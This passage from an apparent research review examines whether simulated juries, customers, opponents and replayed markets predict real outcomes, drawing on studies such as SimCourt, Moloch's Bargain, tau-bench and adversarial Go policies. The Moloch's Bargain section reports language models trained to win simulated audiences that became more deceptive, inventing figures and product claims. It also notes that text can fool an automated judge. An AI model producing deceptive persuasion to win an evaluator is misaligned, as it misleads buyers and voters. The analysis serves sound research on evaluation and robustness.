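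DeepSeek V4 Pro came very close to the human figures. It also raised severity by 0.29 points, and it left 70.3% of decisions unchanged, against 70.2% for people. These totals don't show whether the model and the people changed their minds about the same cases, and there is some reason to doubt that they did. Among the twelve human participants, statements that expressed more remorse went with heavier verdicts, and a common explanation was that remorse sounded like an admission of guilt. Wu reports that DeepSeek's simulated jurors often cited remorse as a reason for leniency. A drafting system trained on a DeepSeek panel might therefore learn to add remorse, even though the human participants tended to punish it.

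That result is only suggestive, because it comes from a regression on 25 cases and nobody varied the remorse while keeping the rest of the statement the same. The human study also could not test the strongest influence on the simulated jurors, which was the match between a juror's politics and a defendant's background. Nearly all twelve participants placed themselves near the political centre, and Wu found that people easily overlooked the defendant's background in a written survey.

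### Predicting sentences in real cases

A simulated court can face a harder test if its cases have real outcomes. *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes SimCourt, in which language models play the judge, prosecutor, defence attorney, defendant and stenographer, with no jury, through the five stages of a Chinese criminal trial. The agents can look up statutes and similar cases, and they revise their strategies after each stage. The researchers ran 200 real cases covering 40 common charges and compared the simulated judge's sentences with the actual ones.

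They scored predicted prison terms in two ways. Relative error is the size of the mistake divided by the actual term, so an error of 0.35 on a 24-month sentence is about eight months. The hit rate is the share of cases in which the predicted term fell within the same statutory range as the actual one. For probation and fines, they counted how often the system correctly predicted whether the court imposed one.

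| Method | Relative error in prison term | Hit rate | Probation | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8b, asked directly | 1.403 | 84.5% | 38.5% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3, asked directly | 0.445 | 85.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% |
| SimCourt without the simulated trial | 0.413 | 87.0% | 50.5% | 68.0% |
| Full SimCourt | 0.350 | 88.0% | 73.0% | 83.5% |

Acting out the trial improved every measure, most of all the predictions about probation. The hit rate is much less informative than it looks. Llama-3-8b's predicted prison terms were off by 140% on average but still fell within the right range 84.5% of the time, so the ranges must be wide enough to count very large errors as hits.

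None of these measures tests whether the court would have acquitted the defendant. The task may also have been easier than forecasting a live case, for two reasons. The researchers took the indictment and evidence from finished case documents, so Wu's objection about facts written up after the decision may apply. They also checked that the case-search tool's database excluded the 200 cases, but the underlying language model could have been trained on some of them.

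The larger problem for a firm that wants to grade closing arguments is that each real case had only one defence. The firm can compare SimCourt's results with what the court decided after that defence, but not with what it would have decided after a better one. Much of SimCourt's accuracy could come from the charge and the defendant's record, which are the same whichever closing the attorney gives.

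Zhang and colleagues also had three legal experts compare simulated proceedings with transcripts of 20 real trials, without telling them which was which. Overall, the experts preferred the simulated judge in 95% of the trials and the simulated prosecutor and attorney in all of them. These preferences measure how well the simulated participants performed, not how realistic they were. A simulated prosecutor who argues better than the ones a firm will meet may be useful for practice, but grading drafts against that prosecutor would understate how well the drafts would do in an ordinary courtroom.

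### A sales pitch tested on simulated and real buyers

Advertisers can show the same text to many people, which makes it far easier to compare simulated audiences directly with real ones. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over a simulated audience, then showed some of the models' writing to people. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for American candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou prompted the models to stay faithful to the source material. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

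The audience consisted of 20 personas, each a copy of GPT-4o-mini with a short biography. The two biographies that El and Zou print describe film characters, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*. For every item, the model wrote two messages, and each persona read both, wrote its thoughts and picked one.

El and Zou used these reactions in two ways:

- **Rejection fine-tuning** discards the less popular message and trains the model to reproduce the winner, along with the reasoning that led to it.
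- **Text feedback** does the same, and also trains the model to predict the thoughts that all 20 personas wrote about the two messages.

They then set each trained model against its untrained version on new items and measured how far the trained model's share of the simulated choices exceeded 50%. Llama's sales pitches gained 6.26 points with rejection fine-tuning and 5.93 with text feedback, while Qwen's gained only 0.08 and 0.52. Gains ranged from 2.41 to 4.87 points in the election task and from 2.43 to 7.51 on social media.

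El and Zou's human test covered only sales pitches from Llama trained with text feedback. They recruited 40 people online and kept the 38 who passed attention checks. Together, the participants compared pitches from the trained and untrained models for 49 products, choosing the one that would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The gain over an even split was 6.2 percentage points with people and 5.93 with simulated buyers. Transfer, the human gain divided by the simulated gain, was therefore about 1.05.

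This is the clearest evidence here that a gain against simulated people can carry over to real ones, but the estimate is imprecise. If all 925 answers are treated as independent, the 95% range for the human gain is about 3.0 to 9.4 points, which puts transfer at roughly 0.5 to 1.6. The true range is wider because the answers came from only 38 people judging 49 pairs. Participants also had no money at stake and never received the product. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims, which might remove some of the gain once customers can check what they are told.

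The same training often made the texts less honest. El and Zou used GPT-4o to check for five kinds of problem. A campaign statement or post counted as disinformation if it contained a figure missing from the source. For example, one post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the source said 78. Sales texts were checked for unfair or deceptive claims. In one, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product listing did not mention the material. The table gives the share of texts with each problem, followed by the relative change from the untrained model.

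| Problem | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Disinformation (elections) | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Populist language (elections) | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
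| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Disinformation (social media) | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |
| Encouraging unsafe acts (social media) | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |

The relative figures can make small changes look large. For the Llama sales model that people tested, the 14.0% rise amounts to about three more pitches in every thousand. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times, and it flagged 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the untrained pitches, against 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the trained ones. Most of the rise therefore comes from one low reading before training. Qwen's rise in social media disinformation is much more solid, since the three readings were between 1.56% and 1.76% before text feedback and between 4.69% and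 4.89% after it. (The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with the 14.0% rise in deception, but the two figures come from different training methods.)

Llama's social media posts became more popular while their rate of disinformation fell, so winning over the audience did not always require making things up. El and Zou also repeated the training with personas described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country. This time, 7 of the 20 rates fell. Misrepresentation and populist language still rose on average, by 18.0% and 19.3%, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 5.7%. Describing the same kind of audience differently can change which undesirable behaviors a model learns.

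We cannot tell from the human test whether such claims helped sell the products. Participants may have preferred the trained pitches because they were better written, and so few were flagged as deceptive that most of the gain probably came from something other than deception. El and Zou also mention that a simulated audience may favor text that matches its own style, which is one way an output can fool an automated judge.

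### Simulated customers who answer back

The buyers in *Moloch's Bargain* read two texts and choose between them, but a negotiator needs a counterpart who replies. The closest evidence comes from tau-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests to airlines and online shops, with a language model normally playing the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 of these simulators with 451 people who played the customers across all 165 tasks. The agent was GPT-5.2 for both the people and the simulators.

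By the benchmark's automatic check, the agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers. Most of the general-purpose simulators produced higher rates, up to 77.8%. Differences in how the customers wrote may explain the gap. People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their turns, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o, and were polite in 15.3%, compared with 49.0% for GPT-4o. In one task, a human customer answered a request for identification with just a name and postcode, could not say which order was involved, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o answered in full sentences and finished in three. A negotiating system trained on counterparts like GPT-4o would get little practice with people who are vague, impatient or unwilling to volunteer information.

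Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of realism into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Other simulators did best on individual measures. The agent's success rate with GPT-4o was closest to its success rate with people, with an average gap of 9.6 percentage points across bands of task difficulty, not much more than the 8.1 points between groups of people. Claude 3 Haiku's ratings of the agent's service were closest to human ratings, but its conversations were so unlike human ones that it scored only 61.8 overall.

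Simulated customers also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1 overrated how human-like the agent seemed by 55% of the length of the scale, and its overall performance by 18%. The automatic check disagreed with human customers too, who judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successes, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. A developer can therefore have a fairly realistic simulated customer and still train on a misleading score.

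More detailed instructions did not reliably help. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. On 50 tasks, its politeness fell from 44% of turns to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But its expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had more success with a narrower instruction to be less polite, which reduced the gap between their simulator and the groups of people it had predicted worst.

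Seshadri and colleagues also measured how much the choice of simulator affects results. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on tau-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who changed the simulator between tests of two versions of an agent could mistake this difference of nearly nine points for an improvement in the agent.

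The failures also had different causes. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the failures with people. In most of the failed conversations with people, the customer had misunderstood the task or left out part of it. Much of the training against simulated customers would therefore address mistakes that matter less in practice, and the agent would have fewer chances to learn to recover from a customer's error.

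### Why a good average can hide a bad ranking

The human part of Seshadri and colleagues' study shows that an accurate average can hide prediction errors. They chose 18 retail tasks so that the agent's success rate with a simulated customer was 0% on three of them, 20% on another three, and so on up to 100%, for an average of 50%. With American customers who spoke Standard American English, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time. The simulated and human rates differed by an average of 11.7 points across the difficulty levels, but errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the overall average.

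Among all American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Tasks that looked moderately difficult in simulation were therefore barely easier with real customers than tasks that looked impossible. Selecting tasks by their simulated results may have caused part of the gap between 0% and 30.8%. The researchers ran each task five times in simulation, and the agent would fail all five runs of a task with a true success rate of 20% about a third of the time. Each level had three tasks, so chance could also account for some of the gap between 60% and 39.0%.

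A drafting system cares about rankings because it has to choose between outputs. Write e(o) for the stand-in's error on output o, so that S(o) = V_0(o) + e(o). The difference between the scores of two drafts is then

S(A) − S(B) = [V_0(A) − V_0(B)] + [e(A) − e(B)]

Average accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a panel to choose the better draft. If a panel overstates every draft's chance of acquittal by 20 points, it still ranks them perfectly, because the error cancels out when drafts are compared. But a panel with an average error of zero can rank drafts backwards if it slightly overrates the weak ones and underrates the strong ones.

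Testing a stand-in on many different cases can hide this problem, since cases usually differ from one another far more than drafts for the same case do. Suppose the real chance of acquittal varies between cases with a standard deviation of 20 points, and between drafts for the same case with a standard deviation of 3. Suppose the panel also makes an independent error on each draft with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that all these quantities are normally distributed. Across all drafts and cases, the correlation between the panel's scores and the real chances would be 0.97. But given two drafts for the same case, the panel would pick the better one only 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. SimCourt's comparison with real sentences is across different cases, but a firm choosing a closing argument needs to know how well the panel ranks drafts for the same case.

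*Moloch's Bargain* compared two texts for the same product, which is the right kind of test, but it reports only the overall preference rate. People might have preferred the trained pitch 56% of the time for every product, or 70% of the time for three fifths of the products and about 35% for the rest. In the second case, a seller who used it everywhere would lose customers on many items. El and Zou do not report whether simulated and human buyers favoured the same pitch for each product, so the result supports the training method on average but provides little evidence about which pitch people would prefer for a given product.

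The accuracy of simulated users also varies between groups of people. Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent's average success rate with simulated users was close to its rate with speakers of Standard American English, but more than ten points above its 39.4% rate with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Across difficulty levels, the gap between simulated and real success rates averaged 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. Among young adults, the gap was 18.9 points both for participants in India and for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

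An error in simulating how one group reacts to a persuasive text can lead to choosing the worse draft. Suppose draft A persuades 60% of one group of jurors and 40% of another, while draft B persuades 50% of each. If every member of a simulated panel reacts like the first group, A will score ten percentage points higher than B. But in a county where the two groups are the same size, the drafts are equally persuasive, and where the second group is larger, B persuades more jurors.

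## What goes wrong when an output is tuned to beat one fixed opponent?

Training against a simulated opponent can produce a poor strategy even if the simulation is initially accurate, because the strategy that earns the most against one opponent may lose badly to another, or to the same opponent if it changes its strategy.

### Paper against a player who likes rock

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player throws rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%, and that a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Always throwing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so it averages 0.25 a round. No strategy does better against this player, so always throwing paper is the best response. A system that trains for long enough against a frozen copy of the player should find it.

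An opponent who notices that a player always throws paper can throw scissors and win every round. The most a player can guarantee in this game is zero, so always throwing paper, which can lose 1 a round, has an exploitability of 1 a round. An even mix of throws avoids that risk but gains nothing on average against an opponent who favors rock.

Let q be the chance that the opponent stays fixed, and assume that an opponent who changes will play a best response. Paper then earns 0.25q − (1 − q) on average. Mixing evenly earns zero, so paper does better only if q is greater than 0.8.

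There is also a compromise between the two:

| Strategy | Against the fixed player | Against a best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always paper | +0.25 | −1 |
| Paper two thirds of the time, rock one third | +0.17 | −0.33 |
| Even mix | 0 | 0 |

The compromise keeps two thirds of paper's gain and carries a third of its risk. It does better than an even mix when q is above 67% and better than pure paper when q is below 89%. A system scored against the frozen player would never settle on the compromise, because the score reflects only the first column.

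A fixed opponent also gives no lasting reason to be unpredictable, because it never learns a player's habits. In rock-paper-scissors, a mix of throws earns the average of what each throw earns, so some single throw always does at least as well as the mix. The same holds for bluffing some of the time in poker or varying the opening offer in a negotiation.

Choosing a stronger opponent does not solve this. Against a player who throws rock, paper and scissors equally often, every strategy averages zero, so a system in training has no signal for preferring one over another. It could end up throwing paper every time and still score the same as an unexploitable player.

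A developer who sees the real opponent switch to scissors might freeze that opponent and retrain the system against it. The system learns rock, the opponent switches to paper, the system learns scissors, the opponent switches to rock, and the third retraining returns the system to paper. In this pattern, which game theorists call a cycle, each version beats the opponent it trained on, but the last version is no better than the first.

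### Specialists in Core War

Rock-paper-scissors has only three moves, so it doesn't show how much specialising matters in a game with room for general skill. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Core War, a 1984 programming game. Players write short programs, called warriors, that share one circular memory of about 8,000 cells. The simulator executes one instruction from each warrior in turn. Code and data share memory, so a warrior can overwrite its rival's code. A process that executes a "DAT" instruction terminates, so some warriors scatter these instructions through memory. Others copy themselves widely, and others search for the enemy before attacking.

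A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote warriors and then modified them over many attempts. Warriors earned fitness by surviving and by outliving their rivals. In a battle between two, the simulator gave out two units of fitness evenly over time, divided among the warriors still alive. A warrior that killed its rival at the halfway point got 1.5 units and the rival got 0.5. The search also kept the best warrior of each behavioural type, defined by how many processes it started and how much memory it touched, so that one early success would not crowd out other approaches.

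In the first experiment, Kumar and colleagues ran a separate search of 1,000 steps against each of 294 fixed opponents, all warriors written by people. Together, the evolved warriors defeated 89.1% of the human ones and defeated or tied with 96.3% (283 of 294). On average, however, a single evolved warrior defeated or tied with only 27.9%.

In the 96.3% figure, a human warrior counts as matched if at least one evolved warrior matched it. Someone who could see which opponent was coming and pick the right specialist might come close to that figure, but someone who had to submit one program in advance would get the 27.9%. A lawyer who does not yet know which prosecutor will take the case is in the same position. The specialists still had some general ability, since a warrior that the language model wrote without any search defeated only 1.7% of the human ones on average.

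### Training against past champions

The second experiment replaced the single opponent with a growing series. Each run began with one human warrior. The search first evolved a warrior to beat it, then in each later round evolved a new one to beat unchanged earlier champions, all fighting in the same memory. Kumar and colleagues varied how many earlier champions took part, from only the latest to the latest ten, and repeated the process from 96 different human warriors.

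The researchers then tested the champions one against one on 317 human warriors. On average, champions from later rounds defeated or tied with a larger share of them, whatever the length of the history. One of the best champions, which the researchers chose as an example of strong performance, defeated 80.1% and defeated or tied with 84.5%. The champions did not gain this skill by practising on the human warriors, since every opponent after the first was itself an evolved program.

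The length of the history mattered more for cycles. Kumar and colleagues counted cycles of three champions, in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first. Training against the last ten champions instead of only the latest reduced the number of cycles by 77%. A search that only has to beat the latest champion can produce a new one that no longer beats older ones, as happens with the retrained rock-paper-scissors player. Training against a longer history lowers the score of a champion that loses to older ones.

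Champions from different runs also became more alike in how they performed against the human warriors, although their code stayed just as varied. This suggests that a general style of play does well against most opponents. This convergence was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs, and the fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponentially growing number of rounds.

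None of these results measures exploitability. The 317 human warriors were a varied test, but none of them had adapted to the champions. A program evolved specifically to beat the strongest champion might well succeed, and each new round of the process is a search for such a program. (How developers can use pools of opponents and worst-case scores without creating new incentives is a question for a later section.)

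### Language models trained against fixed opponents

Several teams have compared training against fixed opponents with **self-play**, in which a system trains against itself. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on tic-tac-toe. One version played against itself, and the other played against a fixed search program that runs 100 simulated games before choosing a move. They then tested both on tic-tac-toe and five other games, including Hanabi, a cooperative card game. They scaled the scores so that 0 is the worst performance observed and 100 is the theoretical best. Cells with two numbers give the scores for moving first and moving second, in that order.

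| Game | Trained by self-play | Trained on a fixed opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 75.30 / 32.10 | 88.00 / 41.95 |
| Connect Four | 30.65 / 14.85 | 20.35 / 5.65 |
| Kuhn poker | 74.15 / 3.42 | 63.15 / 28.84 |
| Leduc Hold'em | 58.36 / 27.65 | 47.38 / 35.55 |
| Mini Hanabi | 50.48 | 34.93 |
| Simple Hanabi | 29.75 | 12.22 |

The model trained against a fixed opponent was the better tic-tac-toe player, although one of the two test opponents in that game was the program it had trained against. It did clearly worse at Connect Four and Hanabi. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model overfitted, but the results from the two poker games fit that explanation less well. In both, the fixed-opponent model was weaker when it moved first and stronger when it moved second. If the two positions count equally, it did better overall at Kuhn poker.

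Two more models were trained on Kuhn poker, a game with very few cards, one through self-play and the other against a fixed opponent. This time the fixed opponent played a Nash equilibrium strategy, which has an exploitability of zero in a two-player game of this kind. The model trained against it scored 76.19 and 15.64 at Kuhn poker, compared with 79.04 and 22.49 for the self-play model. It scored 0 on all five other games. The weaker poker result fits the earlier point about evenly mixed throws, since an equilibrium opponent gives the same reward for many strategies, including exploitable ones. The zeros are harder to explain by strategy alone, because even a poor tic-tac-toe player usually wins sometimes. The model may have lost the ability to produce legal moves in other games.

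These tests measure how well skill carries over to other games, but a law firm or a trader would care more about how well it carries over to other opponents in the same game. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) comes closer to testing that. Big 2 is a card game in which four players race to empty their hands. Patwa trained small neural networks, not language models, in three ways: against their current selves, against earlier saved versions of themselves, and against a rule-based player called Smart. The table gives the share of 1,000 games that the best-performing type of network won against three copies of each test opponent. A player exactly as good as its opponents would win 25%.

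| Training opponent | Against Random | Against Greedy | Against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current self | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Earlier selves | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

Training only against Smart gave the worst results even against Smart. This failure differs from the one in Core War because the network did not find a best response to its own training opponent. Patwa notes that it could have found one in principle, with enough data and exploration. He attributes the failure to Smart always playing the same way, so that games against it keep reaching the same small set of situations. A network playing itself meets weak opponents early and stronger ones as it improves.

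The comparison also favoured self-play because the same number of games gave the network roughly four times as many of its own decisions to learn from. In self-play it controlled all four seats and learned from the decisions made in each, while against Smart it controlled only one. Patwa trained each network once on a laptop, so a second run might also change the gaps.

*Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (Zhang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) gives more reason to think that the supply of useful data matters. The researchers had the language model Qwen2-7B play six games against a random player, search programs of six strengths, or a copy of itself. They then trained it towards moves that tended to lead to wins and away from those that tended to lead to losses. Before training, the model won about 57% of games against the random player and between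 5% and 35% against the search programs. Training on games against its copy led to the best results against four test opponents.

This copy did not adapt during those games, because the model gathered them before learning from them. Zhang and colleagues attribute its advantage to balance. Well-matched players produce more varied games, with similar numbers of good and bad moves. Copying extra examples from games against the weakest search program, until the numbers matched those from self-play, made the trained model worse. Training against a fixed opponent of about the right strength may therefore work well for a while, and some of the benefit researchers credit to adaptation may come from a better match in skill.

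Evenly matched opponents do not stay evenly matched if only one of them learns. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to play two roles, a question-setter and a solver that had to answer the questions using web-style searches. The question-setter was rewarded when the solver failed. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the paper compared full self-play with versions in which only one role learned, and tested the trained models on seven question-answering benchmarks.

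| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 41.5 |
| Only the question-setter learns | 41.7 |
| Only the solver learns | 44.2 |
| Both learn | 49.5 |

When Lu and colleagues trained only the solver, its success rate on the frozen setter's questions soon levelled off near 90%, while its accuracy on two benchmarks rose at first and then fell. A developer watching only the success rate would have missed that decline. When both the solver and the setter learned, the solver's success rate dipped later in training because the questions became harder, but its benchmark results kept improving.

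The experiment shows how a fixed source of challenges stops being difficult for the solver, and why a source that learns needs supervision. A question-setter that learns can win by asking questions that nobody could answer, so Lu and colleagues had to check that each question was answerable from the documents the setter had found. A question-setter is not quite a rival, though, since nobody who later uses the solver will be trying to make it fail.

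### Self-play can overfit too

Schipper, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *PillagerBench* that training against oneself does not solve the problem, so the opponent's failure to change cannot be the only cause. Their agents play two-minute, two-against-two matches in the video game Minecraft. The system they tested, TactiCrafter, uses GPT-4o to write a plan for each match. It adapts by keeping notes on how the game works and what the other team is doing, while the language model itself stays the same.

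TactiCrafter played five matches against one scripted team. In a sixth match against the same team, it finished 1.53 points ahead on average, but against a different scripted team, it finished 2.84 points behind. That loss was still better than its result with no experience, so some of what it had learned applied to other opponents.

The researchers then had TactiCrafter play against a copy of itself and tested it every five matches against the scripted teams. The result depended on the game:

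- **Mushroom War** is mostly about dividing up the work of harvesting mushrooms. Self-play reduced TactiCrafter's average deficit from 8 points to 1.8 after 15 matches.
- **Dash & Dine** has teams grow ingredients and cook dishes, and rivals can destroy the crops that a recipe needs. Here TactiCrafter went from 3 points ahead to 5.2 behind after 20 matches.

In Dash & Dine, how well a plan works depends heavily on the opponent. One scripted team that lives off sweet berries beats every other scripted team except the one that digs up its berry bushes. Schipper and colleagues think that TactiCrafter became too specialised in countering itself. They ran each test only three times, and the results varied greatly between matches, but their explanation fits the rest of the evidence. A system that plays against a copy of itself still faces only one opponent, with one set of habits, even if those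 habits change.

They suggest that TactiCrafter could delete its notes about the opponent before playing a new one and keep its notes about the game. This would be easy for a system that stores the two separately in plain text. But a language model trained on thousands of games stores both in the same parameters, and nobody knows how to delete only what it learned about the opponent.

### Beating the strongest Go programs without playing well

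A high win rate can be unconvincing even when the opponent is strong, as research on Go shows. KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly through self-play, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) froze KataGo and trained a second program solely to beat it. This adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at a superhuman level.

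The researchers reported that human amateurs could easily beat the adversaries they had trained against KataGo. The most successful adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounded it. KataGo evaluated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. An expert human player could learn this strategy and use it without a computer's help.

KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Kumar and colleagues counted cycles of this kind in Core War. A developer who had only the adversary's record against KataGo would have ranked the adversary as the best Go player in the world.

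The result also shows a limit of self-play. KataGo had played an enormous number of games against versions of itself, but it still had a weakness that none of those versions had learned to exploit. A system can play well against every opponent its training produces and still be highly exploitable, because training may never explore the best response to it.

Later attempts to fix the weakness had only partial success. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-built positions that contain the trap, repeatedly training against new adversaries, and using a different type of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood a new adversary trained against the defended program. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring. Some of these defences would have appeared to work if tested only against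 the original adversary, so relying on one fixed opponent can mislead defenders as well as attackers.

### Negotiating with a partner that cannot walk away angry

Negotiation is closer to the tasks that companies might give an AI system. In an early study, *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 conversations in which two people divided books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items, which together were worth 10 points to that person. If the two failed to agree, both got nothing. The researchers trained a model to imitate these conversations, then let one copy improve its score by negotiating with a second, frozen copy.

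Freezing the second copy served partly to keep the learner using normal English, because the two models had drifted away from human language when both were updated.

Against this simulated partner, training raised the learner's average score from 5.4 points to 7.1. With people, its average fell from 4.7 to 4.3, though a difference that small could partly be chance. The share of negotiations with people that ended in a deal also fell, from about 77% to 67%. When people did agree to a deal, the trained model got slightly more from it than the untrained one (6.4 points instead of 6.2). It had learned to hold out for more, which worked on a partner that usually gave in, but people were more willing to leave with nothing.

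None of the people had met the model before or had time to study it, so they had not adapted to it through repeated use. The frozen partner lacked a response that real people had from the start. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the stand-in was accurate until opponents adapted. Here the model learned to exploit a weakness that the stand-in had from the beginning, and the better it did in simulation, the less its simulated results showed about how it would do with real people.

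Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*, tried to fix this by asking an expert to supply responses when the learner explored beyond the original data. Their negotiators did better with both simulated partners and people than negotiators trained by ordinary imitation or reinforcement learning. The improvement came from human judgement about new situations, which a fixed partner built only from old conversations could not provide.

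More capable language models still face a tradeoff between getting a better price and reaching a deal. In *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback* (Fu et al., 2023), one model sold to another while a third advised one side between rounds. The stronger models used the advice and their past negotiations to get better prices, but they were also more likely to lose the deal. A seller trained against one fixed buyer learns the highest price that buyer will accept, and a real buyer with a slightly lower limit will refuse the same offer.

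## How well do replayed and simulated markets predict real trading and bidding results?

Replaying recorded prices is by far the most common way to test a trading strategy, according to Balch and colleagues, but unlike a frozen negotiating partner, the prices don't respond to what the strategy does. Replay uses real data and should work well when a trader's orders are too small for anyone to notice, but it becomes less accurate as the orders grow. Developers can also replay the same history thousands of times and keep whichever strategy happened to do best, which inflates the score even when the orders are tiny.

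### How a purchase moves the price

An exchange keeps a **limit order book** for each stock, which lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. Balch and colleagues give this example:

| Shares wanted | Buying price | Selling price | Shares on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | $585.33 | $585.94 | 200 |
| 18 | $585.32 | $585.98 | 200 |
| 150 | $585.10 | $586.10 | 200 |
| 5 | $585.05 | $586.89 | 300 |
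| 300 | $585.01 | $586.95 | 50 |

The midpoint between the best buying price and the best selling price is $585.635. Suppose a strategy sends a market order for 600 shares, which buys at once at the best prices available. The order takes every share offered at the three lowest selling prices and pays an average of $586.01 a share. The cheapest remaining offer is $586.89, so the midpoint rises by 47.5 cents to $586.11.

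The simplest **backtest**, a test on historical data, would fill the whole order at the old midpoint and leave later prices unchanged. Here that would understate the cost by $223. **Market replay** is more accurate because it rebuilds the order book from recorded orders and removes the 600 shares, so the strategy pays a realistic price for this purchase.

The error comes afterwards, when recorded orders pull the price back to its historical level. Suppose that on the historical day, someone offered 200 shares at $585.95 ten seconds later, while the midpoint was still about $585.64. In the replay, the same offer arrives at the same price, although a real seller who had just seen the price jump would probably have asked for more.

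This matters most for a strategy that trades repeatedly. Suppose a pension fund buys 10,000 shares in ten equal lots, and each lot pushes the price up by 5 cents. If the price recovers fully between purchases, every lot starts from the original price. If the rises are permanent, the tenth lot starts 45 cents higher, and the fund pays an average of 22.5 cents more per share, or $2,250. Replay would leave out most of that cost, so a system trained on it could learn to trade more heavily than would be profitable in a real market.

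### Recorded orders and reacting traders

Balch and colleagues measured how long a price change lasts in a replay and in an **agent-based simulation**, where simulated traders make up the market.

The researchers replayed an hour of recorded activity in one stock, with more than 86,000 events. A test agent sent one market order for twice the number of shares available at the best price, and the researchers compared the midpoint with its path in a replay without the order. They ran this test separately for 100 purchases and 100 sales. The midpoint jumped and then drifted back. After sales it returned to the recorded path and stayed there, but after purchases its recovery was slower and less stable. In a smaller set of runs, they varied the order size from half to ten times the quantity at the best price. Larger orders moved the price further, and their effect took longer to fade.

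The agent-based market had 100 simulated traders. Each arrived at random times, decided at random whether to buy or sell, and set a price using its own noisy estimate of the stock's value and the profit it wanted. The test agent then bought or sold everything available within 1% of the best price. The researchers ran each simulation twice with the same random numbers, once with this large order and once without it, so any difference between the price paths came from the order. Over 100 pairs, the price settled at a new level instead of returning to the old one.

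The lasting change has two main causes. Each simulated trader values an extra share less when it already owns many, so trading with the test agent changed how much a trader valued its next share. The traders would also accept a smaller profit to trade immediately, so changes in current prices affected what they did.

Balch and colleagues say that the lasting effect fits existing models of price impact more closely than the replay's fading one, but they do not conclude that agent-based simulation is better. As mentioned earlier, its background traders may be unrealistic. Those in the experiment estimated the stock's value from their own observations, for example, whereas real traders may take a large purchase as a sign that the buyer knows something. The weakness the researchers name in replay is that a learning strategy may come to rely on price patterns that would disappear if the market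 responded. (A later section describes an agent that exploited a simulated order book.)

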